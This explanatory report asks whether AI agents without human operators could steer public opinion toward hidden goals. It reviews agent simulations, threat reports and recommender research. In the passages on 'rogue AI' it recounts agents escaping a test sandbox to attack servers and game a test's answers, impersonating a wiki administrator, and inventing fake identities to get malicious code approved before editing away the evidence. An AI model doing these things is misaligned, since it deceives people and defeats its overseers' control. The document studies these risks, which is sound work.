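# Can an AI with no human operator steer the information environment toward a hidden goal?

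## What is being asked, and four explanations to tell apart

Governments, parties, companies and enthusiasts have long tried to shape public opinion, and for some years they have used software to do it. Most of that software repeated what its owners wrote. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can write the posts themselves, answer replies and decide what to do next. Could an AI system that nobody directs use news, feeds, search results and online conversation to influence a society in pursuit of a hidden goal? What evidence would distinguish its work from that of people acting together?

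In an invented case, several thousand accounts on a large social network begin to claim, over a fortnight, that the country's water companies are hiding a contamination. The accounts differ in tone and language, and some are years old. Small news sites repeat the claim, and it soon appears in search results and chatbot answers. The network's investigators find no common employer, payments or pattern of office hours, and nobody claims responsibility. A foreign ministry may be running the campaign and hiding its involvement well. One person may have started a program in the spring and forgotten about it. The network's ranking software may have promoted water scares because they hold attention, until ordinary users were copying one another. Or an AI system may be pursuing a purpose that no person gave it. All four cases could look the same from outside for the first week or so.

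### The terms

Here, the information environment means everything through which a population learns about the world and about what others think, including news, feeds, search, chatbots and online discussion. Alicia Wanless, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defines it more broadly in an interview with EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against disinformation (*Disinformation is one problem among many in the information environment*, 2024). She includes the people themselves, the means they use to process information, what they make with those means, and the relations among all of these. She also says that outsiders may never know whether a person who spread a falsehood knew it was false unless that person admits it, which bears on the water case.

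Steering means shifting what many people see or believe in a consistent direction, whether or not anyone intends it. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates several things that people often lump together when they talk about manipulation, including incentive, intent and covertness. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. It has intent, in the paper's sense, if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. For example, a video service that trains its recommender to keep people watching gives it an incentive to draw them into a long series, because viewers who have already watched hours of a series tend to continue. The recommender may not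 plan any of this, and a system may never act on an incentive because it lacks the data or training. But if the recommender does consistently shift what many people see, that counts as steering even without a plan.

A hidden goal is an outcome that a system reliably acts to bring about without disclosing it to the people it deals with or the people who run it. The word "reliably" excludes accidental effects. Carroll and colleagues cite a rough test for agency from Kenton and colleagues, which is whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a system with a goal looks for another route to the outcome when one is blocked. The requirement that the goal be undisclosed excludes systems that are merely hard to understand. Nobody fully understands a large ranking algorithm, but that doesn't mean it is hiding something. The definition doesn't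 require the system to be conscious.

An influence operation is, roughly, an organised effort to change what some audience believes or does. In *How Do You Define a Problem Like Influence?*, Wanless and Pamment (2019) documented inconsistent terminology across industry, government and the press, and argued for a broad definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the subject gives a narrower Pentagon definition, in which forces use information capabilities to "influence, disrupt, corrupt, or usurp the decision making of adversaries". That wording assumes an actor with an aim, so anyone who calls the water case an influence operation has already assumed that somebody is conducting it.

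"Coordinated inauthentic behaviour" is a more careful phrase. It means accounts working together while misleading others about who they are or who runs them, and it applies whether a hired staff or software runs the accounts. According to *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), the classic form relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts to inflate a message's popularity until the platform's algorithms gave it more visibility. The paper's main example from before generative AI is the 2016 Twitter operation run by Russia's Internet Research Agency, which had state backing and a human staff. Attribution means establishing who or what produced an act, and on whose instruction.

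### How a language-model agent runs

An AI agent is a language model that has tools, memory and a task, and chooses its own successive actions. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. They set OpenAI's ("systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf") beside one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own process and tools. They prefer to grade systems along five dimensions. Two of these matter most for the water case: autonomy, the capacity to operate without outside guidance, and goal-directed behaviour. A system can have a lot of autonomy but little goal-directed behaviour, such as a program that posts all night without any particular goal.

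OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that people install on their own machines, is a convenient example because its workings are public. The user keeps a folder of plain text files, with separate files for operating instructions, the agent's persona and limits, a profile of the user, and sometimes long-term memory. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* page, the program copies these files into the model's prompt when a session opens. The model itself carries nothing over between sessions, so the agent remembers only what it or someone else has written down. The agent can rewrite any of these files, including its own instructions, as *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) notes in its account of a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to make such agents misbehave.

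The model and the program then work in a loop. The model reads the prompt and outputs a request to read a file, run a command, fetch a page or send a message. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model outputs the next request.

The loop usually starts with a message from a person, but a clock can also start it. Every thirty minutes by default, the "heartbeat" in earlier versions of OpenClaw sent the model a standing prompt to read a checklist and follow it strictly. If nothing needed attention, the model returned a fixed acknowledgement, which the program discarded, so the user saw nothing. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* page, ordinary scheduled jobs have since replaced this mechanism, and a new installation includes one half-hourly check that the user can edit or permanently delete.

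Bau Lab, one of the groups that ran the trial, writes on its page *OpenClaw AI Agents* that such an agent "keeps running whether or not you're talking to it". But Shapira and colleagues report that people set off most of what their agents did, and that the agents readily fell back on asking for instructions even after being told to act alone. The trial covered six agents in early 2026, and the scheduler often failed to fire, so the results are weak evidence about later systems. They do show that a program can have a timer and a tool without pursuing projects of its own.

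### Four things "no human operator" can mean

Several parties may be behind an agent. The developer built the model. The deployer put the system to use. The operator runs it and can instruct or stop it. The owner holds the account or the machine and gets the bill. One hobbyist can fill every role except the developer's, while in a marketing campaign the four roles may belong to a laboratory, an agency, a freelancer and a client who have never met.

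Papers use these words differently. The "owner" in *Agents of Chaos* is close to what this report calls the operator. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) uses "operator" for whoever builds and deploys the agent and holds its account with the company hosting the model. In the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), the "operator" is a kind of user. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts that scale and defines the operator as a user who directs every action the agent takes. Under that definition, nearly every agent of concern lacks an operator, but that is not what this report means by an AI with no human operator.

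"No human operator" can mean that nobody chose the aim. For example, engineers design a feed to maximise viewing time without anyone intending it to make people afraid of tap water. The phrase can also mean that nobody directs the system's actions. At the top of the *Levels of Autonomy* scale, the agent plans and executes everything. The user, called an "observer", chose the aim but can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off switch.

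"No human operator" can mean that nobody is watching, so logs exist but no one reads them. One ordinary reason, according to the companies in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), is that deployers find it hard to oversee every agent and every decision, even though regulators want them to answer for an agent's conduct. The phrase can also mean that nobody could stop the system. Practitioners in the same study feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear owner to switch them off. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) considers the extreme case, an AI that causes harm and has no identifiable human owner or guardian.

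Each of these conditions can hold without the others. Nobody watches a forgotten agent on a paid server, but its owner could still cancel the server. A whole department might watch a system with a hidden goal and have the power to turn it off, but see no reason to because the goal is hidden from them too. The question therefore involves only the first two conditions, that nobody chose the aim and that nobody guides the acts toward it.

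Another possibility is that an operator exists but nobody can find them. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that uses an invented human identity and is the only actor anyone can identify. A person may still have been giving it instructions throughout. Chocron and colleagues explain why such gaps in attribution are routine. The site where the agent posts cannot see which account called the model, and the company hosting the model can see the account but not what the agent did outside its systems. In the water case, the investigators' failure to find an operator does not yet show that there was none.

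### The four explanations

| Explanation | Who chose the aim | Who chooses the acts | Is anything concealed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed operation | People | People, or software under their guidance | Usually: who runs the accounts, and that they work together |
| Unattended agent | A person set the software going, perhaps with a vague task | The software, with nobody choosing or reviewing the acts in question | Perhaps the person's identity; the software has no secret aim of its own |
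| Undirected process | Nobody chose the pattern, though people may have chosen a measure such as clicks | Ranking systems, publishers and users, each responding to what is in front of them | No aim exists to conceal, though the workings may be obscure |
| Concealed-goal system | No person; the aim is the AI's own | The AI | Yes: the aim itself |

A directed operation may use AI to write everything it publishes, so proof that software wrote the posts does little to rule one out. It is harder to distinguish an unattended agent from a concealed-goal system. Chocron and colleagues imagine an agent told to reduce cancellations at a subscription business. It finds that guilt-laden messages work, and escalates until it is harassing customers. Although nobody chose the harassment, this is an unattended agent, because a person chose the aim and the agent hides nothing. Chocron and colleagues add that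 over long tasks agents may derive intermediate goals that their operators never specified. Such a goal is not a concealed goal as long as it serves the assigned task and the agent does not hide it.

Evidence helps us choose among the four explanations only to the extent that it is more probable under one than under another. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable it is. If hired staff working in shifts would be just as likely as software to post around the clock, then round-the-clock posting has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't help us tell the two apart.

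The explanations can also combine in one operation. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which takes Mali and Ethiopia as its cases, treats hybrid operations as systems spread across people and machines, and proposes studying swarms as a matter of degree. Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memory, coordinate toward shared objectives, adapt, can work across platforms, and need some human oversight, though minimal. One adversary could run thousands of such personas, which adapt locally and periodically synchronise with a central node. Schroeder and colleagues expect this to blur the line between command and behaviour that emerges from the group.

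Different explanations can apply to the same case at different times. Suppose a ministry did commission the water story. Its contractor loses the contract but leaves the agents running, and by summer they have moved on to hospitals. The feed promotes alarming posts, and thousands of real users take up the theme without ever encountering an agent. Claims can also pass from one system to another. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) describes how ordinary misinformation that an agent reads while browsing on a timer can enter its memory and later influence its behaviour in other sessions. The experiments used a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, which a later update partly changed. This means a paid propagandist's sentence could reappear in the writing of a stranger's agent without either person knowing. Each explanation should therefore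 apply to a set of acts over a stretch of time, because the question of what "the campaign" was may have no single answer.

### Three views, and where they divide

One view is that people are always behind any steering of the information environment. Someone paid for the servers, wrote the instructions or stood to gain, and talk of autonomous software mostly helps hide their role. A second view is that media can be steered without anyone intending it, because systems that select for attention push content in a consistent direction even though nothing in them represents that direction as an aim. A third view is that an AI could hold a concealed aim and pursue it through media. Someone can accept that this is possible while doubting that it has ever happened.

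The second and third views are compatible with each other, but both conflict with the "always" in the first. Much also depends on how broadly the first view's defenders define "behind". If it includes anyone who built or started anything, the view is true of every machine and doesn't help investigators. So one disputed point is how much a person must have chosen, or at least foreseen, to count as directing what a system did.

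Another is whether anyone can establish that a system has a goal, either from its behaviour or from inside the model, or whether "goal" is only a convenient way for observers to describe it. There is also a practical dispute over whether a system without human help could keep its accounts and computing power long enough to matter, and whether it would change many minds if it did, since persuading people may be harder than posting. Investigators disagree about which traces distinguish unattended software from people at work, a problem that has arisen in practice on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only. When the traces don't settle the matter, the conclusion depends on how probable each explanation was to begin with. Someone who already accepts the dead Internet theory, the popular claim that bots have largely displaced people online, will interpret the water case very differently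 from someone who has spent a career exposing troll farms.

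## The view that people are always behind it

Investigators who have spent years exposing troll farms have good reason to look for a person behind a campaign. The news report *Evolution, not revolution* quotes Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, describing the misuse his company had found as "new tools to do the same old job". OpenAI had by then disrupted more than 40 malicious networks since early 2024, and most of what it found was people using ChatGPT to improve existing tactics. Nimmo gave the example of a Chinese covert operation that generated its social media posts instead of writing them by hand.

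The argument that people will always be behind an AI's hidden goal has three steps. An AI agent acts on a task, because the model does nothing until a prompt arrives. Tasks come from people, who type the prompt or write the checklist that a timer sends. So an agent that picks its own words, targets and hours is still serving a purpose someone else chose, much as a courier who chooses the route still gets the address from someone else. In the water case, this would mean that someone whom investigators haven't found yet wanted the public to distrust the water companies.

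The argument depends mostly on its second step. Two simulations fit the argument better than their papers suggest, since the papers present them as campaigns that ran without human guidance, which might seem to count against that step.

### The USC simulation

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of X with fifty agents, all running on Llama 3.3 70B. Ten agents ran a political campaign. The other forty played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election, and half of them leaned toward the campaign's politics and half against. In each round, an agent received up to 100 posts, half from accounts it followed and half from a random sample of the rest. It could post, comment, re-share, like or follow. Each run lasted fifty rounds, and the researchers ran each condition three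 times.

All ten campaign agents had instructions to promote a candidate and spread a hashtag that nobody else knew at the start. In the first condition they knew only this goal. In the second they also had a list of their teammates. In the third they met in a private channel every five rounds, reviewed how their posts had done, and each made three recommendations. A separate agent ranked the five most useful strategies and sent them back to the group.

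| Measure | Goal only | Teammates named | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to each other | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Density of links among campaign agents | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Similarity of the text of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Share of original posts carrying the hashtag | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | – |
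| Re-shares by ordinary agents per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 | – |

Density here is the fraction of possible comment and re-share links between campaign agents that actually formed. Telling agents who their teammates were raised density as much as joint planning did, which the researchers count among their most interesting findings. One agent said it was re-sharing a post because several teammates had already engaged with it. In the planning sessions, the agents chose tactics that real campaigns use, such as boosting posts that had already done well and repeating shared phrases. As the campaign became more organised, ordinary agents re-shared its posts more, but they didn't comment on them more often, and the audience didn't become more diverse.

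In the first column, campaign agents that didn't know who their teammates were still directed 82 per cent of their re-shares to one another and wrote very similar posts. Some of this may be because the ten agents were copies of one model and received the same instruction.

The paper also gives two accounts of what the agents were told. The main text says that no agent received explicit guidelines for coordinating. The appendix says that the prompt naming the teammates added "explicit instructions for coordination", which makes it harder to attribute the effect only to agents knowing their teammates. The appendix also says that a random draw determined which actions agents took, while the model wrote the content. If so, the model decided less than the word "autonomous" suggests.

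Orlando and colleagues acknowledge that fifty agents is a small number, that ten campaign agents can form only a limited number of links, and that they used one model, one hashtag and three runs per condition. Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, an article from USC's engineering school, reports that the researchers later repeated the simulation with 500 agents and found consistent results. Ballon explains that a government, political operative or other bad actor first "sets a goal and designates a network of AI agents as a team", although the article's headline includes the words "Without Human Direction". The prompts have blanks for the candidate, the hashtag and the teammates' names, which a person fills in.

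### IO Factory

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a much larger campaign. The main runs had 10,000 simulated users and 1,000 AI operators with public accounts. An AI manager with no account sent the operators private guidance. The campaign had ten phases, which began with reconnaissance and narrative design and went on to publishing material, relaying it through other accounts, working it into wider conversations and amplifying it. Toward the end, the manager assessed progress and could send the campaign back to an earlier phase.

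In *How we built and ran the first fully autonomous information operation* (Olejnik), the lead researcher describes an operating loop with six stages. The system observes the platform, measures how far the simulated population has moved, and revises its guidance. It then selects an action, generates text if needed, and submits the action for validation before it takes effect. The validator is an ordinary program that checks each proposed action against the operator's permissions, the current phase and the limits of the experiment.

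The researchers gave each simulated user a score from 0 to 10 on a question such as how much they trust public institutions. When a user encountered a post and the encounter entered measurement, a language model acting as judge rated the post's relevance, stance and persuasiveness, along with its own confidence. A fixed formula then set the change in the user's score:

Δ = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

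p is the judged persuasiveness of the post, τ is the user's trust in its source, u is a weight for that user, and r shrinks when the user has seen the same post before. λ is the rate at which opinion on this topic can change, d is the direction in which the post pushes opinion, and γ is the judge's confidence. If any of them is zero, the score does not change.

The paper's main result is the "directional lift", which is the average change in users' scores during a run with the campaign minus the change in a matched run without it. A positive number means movement in the intended direction. Across thirteen matched pairs of runs, the lift was 0.132 for support for eating insects, 0.130 for trust in Russia, and 0.336 for reduced trust in public institutions. All three were statistically significant, though small on a scale of ten. Olejnik and colleagues warn that the figures don't estimate real-world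 persuasion. The simulated users changed their minds by a rule the researchers had written. The comparison runs had no campaign, so the experiment doesn't show whether an AI manager does better than a human one or a fixed script.

The campaigns were "fully autonomous" only in how they were carried out. Before each run, the researchers specified what the campaign should influence, in which direction, and within what limits. The manager and operators then chose the individual actions without anyone approving them, which is a fairly advanced form of autonomy. The same software raised trust in Russia in one set of runs and lowered trust in public institutions in another because its settings differed.

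Both experiments illustrate the sceptic's second step, but they can't test it. Each research team gave its agents a goal because it wanted to study how agents pursue one, and neither team tested whether agents without a goal would adopt one.

### Campaigns that investigators traced to people

Companies that run large language models see some real influence campaigns through the organisers' prompts. The clearest example of human direction comes from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. At the end of the month the user asked it to polish a status report that clearly described the same campaign, by then under way. OpenAI's investigators found the campaign's hashtag and memes on several platforms,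 where hardly anyone had viewed them. The user's documents described a wider programme of "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts.

Here the model was replaceable. The organisation had an aim, lost one of its tools, and carried on with others.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation by LKM Company, a French advertising agency, that used Claude to write and rewrite articles for about 70 fake news sites. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and a network of more than 250 fake X accounts commented on them. A reader would have had trouble finding a consistent political aim, because the sites took different sides depending on who was paying. Anthropic couldn't confirm who the customers were, and most of the articles it identified drew little response from real readers.

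In the Bangladeshi case that Anthropic describes, the person did much less from day to day. Someone in Gaibandha District wrote a program that requested fabricated news from Claude in fixed batches of fifteen headlines, three detailed stories and fifteen image prompts. Other steps turned the output into audio and video, and a second script queued the videos on YouTube well in advance. According to Anthropic, the system ran "semi-autonomously with minimal human oversight" once its owner had set it up. But the owner chose the party to promote and the opponents to smear, aimed the material at rural viewers with limited literacy, and rotated through 29 Claude accounts to avoid detection. Anthropic found no evidence that the party was involved.

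Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) describes an earlier case in which a group used Claude to run more than 100 social media bots. The model also made "tactical engagement decisions", including whom to engage, but the group's clients set the political aims.

Sometimes the model's part in a campaign is small even when its text is widely used. A Russian operation promoted a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, with posts written by ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) calls AI a "supporting tool" in that campaign. The institute's website relied largely on older methods. Of 36 articles that OpenAI's investigators sampled, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes another group of users who asked ChatGPT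 to write code for automating their logins. They also asked it to polish their work reports, which suggests that they reported to someone.

These cases support the view that people are behind AI campaigns, but they are weaker evidence that people are always behind them than their number suggests. A company that investigates an account will nearly always find an account holder, even if the account was used by an agent that a hobbyist set up and forgot. Finding one therefore barely helps distinguish a directed operation from an unattended agent. The Takaichi campaign and the French agency are stronger evidence because their content followed what people wanted. The campaign continued after the model refused, and the agency's articles changed sides depending on the customer.

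The companies also see only what happens on their own services. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories*, argued that these services are poorly suited to sustained covert operations, because the provider can detect the activity, shut it down and publish what it found. A careful government would run an open model on its own machines, where no provider is watching. An agent that nobody directs could also run on machines that no provider watches.

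### The case against "rogue AI"

In the summer of 2026 the dispute turned to incidents in which nobody had asked for a campaign. The best known began with an OpenAI test of hacking skills. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet and from one another escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on an independent investigation by the evaluation group METR, wrote that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and that 700 had worked together on the attack.

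In Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure*, Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do". He said the test environment's security was extremely lax, and the agents communicated with each other because they had been rewarded for doing so. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security firm SentinelOne who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the attack an example of negligence rather than a case of a super-capable AI going rogue.

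Glyn Moody makes a related complaint in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). He objects that the word "rogue" turns a failure of containment into a story about a machine's character, and calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the issues that matter. He doesn't think the incidents were harmless, and part of his article is about researchers who want AI development to slow down.

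The investigators' findings about the agents' aim mostly support the sceptics. Cotra had expected to find that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to their tasks, but they had worked out a general method for reverse-engineering the answer to any task in the test. This was large-scale cheating, but it served the score they had been set to earn, so explaining it doesn't require a purpose beyond the task.

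Two other incidents that Techdirt recounts are closer to influence operations, because they involved deceiving people. OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and some of them posted under a near-copy of an administrator's username, with one Latin letter swapped for a lookalike Cyrillic one. During a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to persuade a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

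### Whether setting a task makes someone the author of the means

AISI's staff set the agent a security test. They hadn't approved the fake identities, and first learned from a security alert that something was wrong. If a political consultant had used invented supporters to win over a stranger, any investigator would call it a small influence operation and ask who was running it. The institute's staff were running the agent but did not direct the deception, which makes this an unattended agent.

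Guerrero-Saade's word, "negligence", also supports the idea that someone can be responsible, legally or morally, for what an agent did without having directed it. A charge of negligence makes most sense when the person accused did not choose the harm. A landlord who ignores faulty wiring, for example, may be to blame for a fire without having planned one.

A person directs an act if they chose it, or if they chose a plan in which they expected acts of that kind. Counting only the acts they personally approved would be too lenient, because anyone who gave a thousand fake accounts the aim of raising trust in Russia would know that the accounts would deceive people, whatever words the software picked. By this standard, a real campaign built like IO Factory would be directed even if nobody running it read a single post. The standard also covers the Bangladeshi news factory. If its owner had stopped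 checking, the queued videos would have kept appearing and serving the party the owner had set out to help. It excludes AISI's staff, who had no plan that included inventing supporters for a piece of malicious code.

The second step of the sceptic's argument also gets weaker the longer an agent runs. A person sets the first task, but after that a manager agent like IO Factory's writes tasks for other agents, and an agent such as OpenClaw can rewrite its own instructions. In the hacking cases that Anthropic describes, people kept the decisions that mattered most to them, such as choosing targets and reviewing results, even though some scheduled jobs collected stolen data with no human involvement. Someone who reviews the results every week and lets the work continue is still directing it in a meaningful sense, but that is harder to claim of someone who stopped checking months ago.

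A defender of the view can answer any hard case by going one step further back, from the operator to the developer or the engineers who decided what to reward in training, but the claim then becomes true by definition. Misra's remark risks the same problem if it is taken as a general rule. Training shapes nearly everything a model does, including any unwanted aim it might acquire and conceal. "It did what it was trained to do" would therefore be as true of a system with a concealed goal as of a scheduling assistant, so it can't help anyone tell the two apart. As a comment on the Hugging Face attack, the remark is the more definite claim that the agents' rewards and some poor security explain their conduct, with no further purpose needed.

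One testable version of the view says that behind every campaign is a person whose change of mind would change the campaign's direction. The French agency's sites clearly fit this description, since a new customer could mean a new political line. It would count against the view if an owner changed an agent's instructions and its posts kept pushing in the old direction, or if owners with opposite politics found their agents all promoting the same cause. None of the operations described above seems to fit either case. But the test requires an owner whom investigators can find and question, and they often don't have one. The agent known as MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a software volunteer before anyone knew who ran it, and on Moltbook researchers have had to look for signs of human involvement in the timing of posts.

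## The view that media can be steered with nobody intending it

If investigators can't find anyone whose change of mind would redirect a campaign, that person may be well hidden or may not exist. Philosophers were arguing about events that nobody planned long before software ranked what people read. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper attacked what he called the "conspiracy theory of society", the view that explaining a social event means finding the people who wanted it and plotted to bring it about. He thought this overlooked how often actions have results that nobody wants. For example, someone who urgently needs a house doesn't want prices to rise, but entering the market as a buyer pushes them up a little.

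Pigden (1995), in *Popper Revisited or What Is Wrong with Conspiracy Theories?*, accepts the argument but calls its target "a theory no sane person maintains". Hardly anyone believes that successful plotters cause every social event, and there can be a great many plots even if that belief is false. Pigden gives the example of George II. When he came to the throne, he hesitated in public over who should be prime minister, and rival factions in Parliament bid for his favour by offering to raise the royal allowance. The king may have been undecided and happened to profit, or his immediate circle may have planned it, and the bidding would have looked the same either way. Defenders of Popper reply that he never meant to deny such plots, and that he was objecting to social scientists who stop investigating once they have found somebody's intention.

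For the water case, this means that investigators shouldn't assume a planner, but Popper's argument gives them no reason to rule one out.

### Patterns without a planner

*Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An invisible-hand explanation shows how a pattern that looks designed arose from the actions of agents who had no such pattern in mind, as when someone traces the water scare to a ranking formula and a lot of worried readers. A hidden-hand explanation shows that somebody intended events that look accidental or unrelated, as when someone traces the scare to a foreign ministry.

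Nozick describes two processes that can produce a pattern without a designer. A filtering process removes whatever doesn't fit the pattern. For example, a feed that drops posts with few clicks may after a month contain mostly alarming posts, even if nobody has started writing more of them. In an equilibrium process, each participant adjusts to local conditions, which changes the conditions for its neighbours. For example, an editor notices that a rival's frightening headline did well and writes a slightly more frightening one. The two processes can also combine, because the pattern that some participants produce may become the filter that others face. Readers who copy one another's clicks may end up determining which small news sites stay in business.

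People can tell a loose story of this kind about almost anything, so the idea needs conditions. Edna Ullmann-Margalit set out the best-known ones in a 1978 article, which Curren (1987) quotes and criticises in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*. The explanation must begin before the pattern exists, with people who have ordinary beliefs and goals and no conception of the pattern. It must then proceed through stages to the finished pattern without a designer, and each stage should read like the normal course of events.

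Her most detailed example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Seventy people, half of them black and half white, live along a line of houses in random order. Each person's neighbourhood consists of their own house and the four nearest on each side, and all they want is not to be in the minority there. Anyone who is in the minority moves to the nearest place where they would not be. After two rounds of moving, everyone is content and they live in six segregated clusters, though nobody in the model wanted segregation.

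Curren objects that a list of plausible stages is not yet a mechanism. An explanation must also identify what drives the change from one stage to the next. In Schelling's model, the drivers are the wish not to be outnumbered and the rule for moving. By the same standard, "the algorithm did it" does not explain the water scare. An explanation would have to include what the ranking software measured, why claims about contaminated water scored well, and which reader responses to those claims raised the score of the next one.

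In *The Invisible Hand and the Cunning of Reason* (1997), Ullmann-Margalit separates the aggregative model, in which many people's acts add up to a pattern, from an evolutionary one, in which some patterns survive because of their effects. Curren illustrates the evolutionary model with the Hopi rain ceremony, which on one theory persists because it brings scattered members of the group together, whatever its effect on the weather. According to Ullmann-Margalit, conservatives who use the invisible hand against social planners have confused the two models. Explaining how an arrangement arose doesn't establish that it survived because it works well. Likewise, the fact that a pattern in a feed emerged by itself is no reason to think it must be good for readers.

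### Why a changed user can be worth more

A recommender system is software that chooses which items each user sees. Typically it predicts how likely a user is to click on each item, shows the items with the highest predicted chances, records what the user does, and adjusts its predictions. It therefore learns from people who have been reading what it chose for them. If a month of crime stories makes someone more interested in crime, the system's new data partly reflect its own earlier choices.

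Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this "auto-induced distributional shift" in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. "Distributional shift" is the standard term for a change in the data a system receives, and the shift is auto-induced when the system's own predictions or behaviour cause it. Such a shift can raise a system's score in two ways. If the score measures the accuracy of its predictions, the shift can make users more predictable, since a user who clicks on every football story and nothing else is easier to predict than one who clicks on a random half of everything. If the score counts clicks, the shift can give users a strong appetite for one cheap and plentiful kind of item, which leads to more clicks than mild interests do.

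In a hypothetical example, a calm user clicks on an ordinary item with probability 0.30 and on a provoking one with probability 0.20. After seeing one provoking item, the user clicks on further provoking items with probability 0.60. A short-sighted system picks the item most likely to get a click now, while a far-sighted one maximises clicks over ten rounds.

| System | Round 1 | Rounds 2 to 10 | Expected clicks |
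|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | Ordinary item, 0.30 | Ordinary items, 9 × 0.30 = 2.70 | 3.0 |
| Far-sighted | Provoking item, 0.20 | Provoking items, 9 × 0.60 = 5.40 | 5.6 |

The far-sighted system gets a tenth of a click less in the first round and three-tenths more in every later round, so its total is higher by the end of the second round (0.80 against 0.60). Even a system that heavily discounts each round relative to the one before will provoke the user, as long as a click in the next round counts for a little more than a quarter of a click now.

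The numbers are invented, and the result depends on users staying. If provoking items drove away more than about 13.5 per cent of the remaining users after each round, while ordinary items drove away none, provocation would lose its advantage. A platform whose users leave that easily has a commercial reason to avoid provoking them.

### Selection can do the looking ahead

Recommenders that don't plan ahead can also be dangerous. Even if a company trains each one to maximise only the next click, the company still chooses between recommenders, and that choice can favour the ones that change people.

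Suppose a company runs a hundred short-sighted recommenders, each with its own group of calm users. Ninety have estimated the click rates correctly and show ordinary items. The other ten learned from a small, unlucky sample and overestimate the probability that calm users will click on provoking items, at 0.35. These ten therefore show a provoking item in the first round, and it gets fewer clicks than predicted. But by the second round their users have changed and click on provoking items with probability 0.60. Unless the users' interest in ordinary items has also risen to that level, these recommenders will keep showing provoking items, and their records will now appear to justify the original mistake.

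After ten rounds, each of the ten mistaken systems has collected 5.6 expected clicks per user and each of the accurate ones 3.0. If the company copies the best performer, every user gets a provoking feed from then on. If it more cautiously gives each design a share of users in proportion to its clicks, the mistaken design grows from 10 per cent of users to about 17 per cent after one comparison, 28 after two, 42 after three and 57 after four, assuming that each comparison starts with calm users. Each recommender optimises only for the next click, and none represents the change from a calm user to an agitated one. Longer-term effects count only because the company adds up ten rounds of clicks before it decides what to keep. If it had compared the systems on their first round, the mistaken ones would have lost, with 0.20 expected clicks per user against 0.30 for the accurate ones.

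Krueger and colleagues studied this effect with a training method that runs several copies of a learner and periodically replaces the weaker copies with variants of the stronger ones. In their simplest test, one action gives more reward now but reduces the reward in the next round. A learner trained to maximize only immediate reward should always take it. When this selection between copies was added, learners could learn to forgo the immediate reward, which implies that something in the process was responding to later rounds.

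Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when the learner behaves as if it were absent. They want designers to keep some incentives hidden, since a change in the training method can expose them. A hidden goal is nearly the opposite, because the system acts on it.

They also propose rotating learners among different environments during training as a remedy. In the example, each recommender would get a different group of users every round. A recommender that provoked its users would do worse in the first round, and a different recommender would get the extra clicks later.

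### The early simulations, and what followed

Evans and Kasirzadeh's *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) examines systems that plan ahead. It treats recommendation as a series of decisions, in which each item affects both the immediate reward and the state of the user who receives the next one. Evans and Kasirzadeh diagrammed the causal links between recommendation, user and reward to find ways a system could increase its reward. One way is to change the user's preferences, which they call "user tampering". They then trained a recommender with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will eventually follow from each available action. In a simulated market for political media, it learned to make early recommendations that polarised users, because polarised users responded more reliably to later recommendations.

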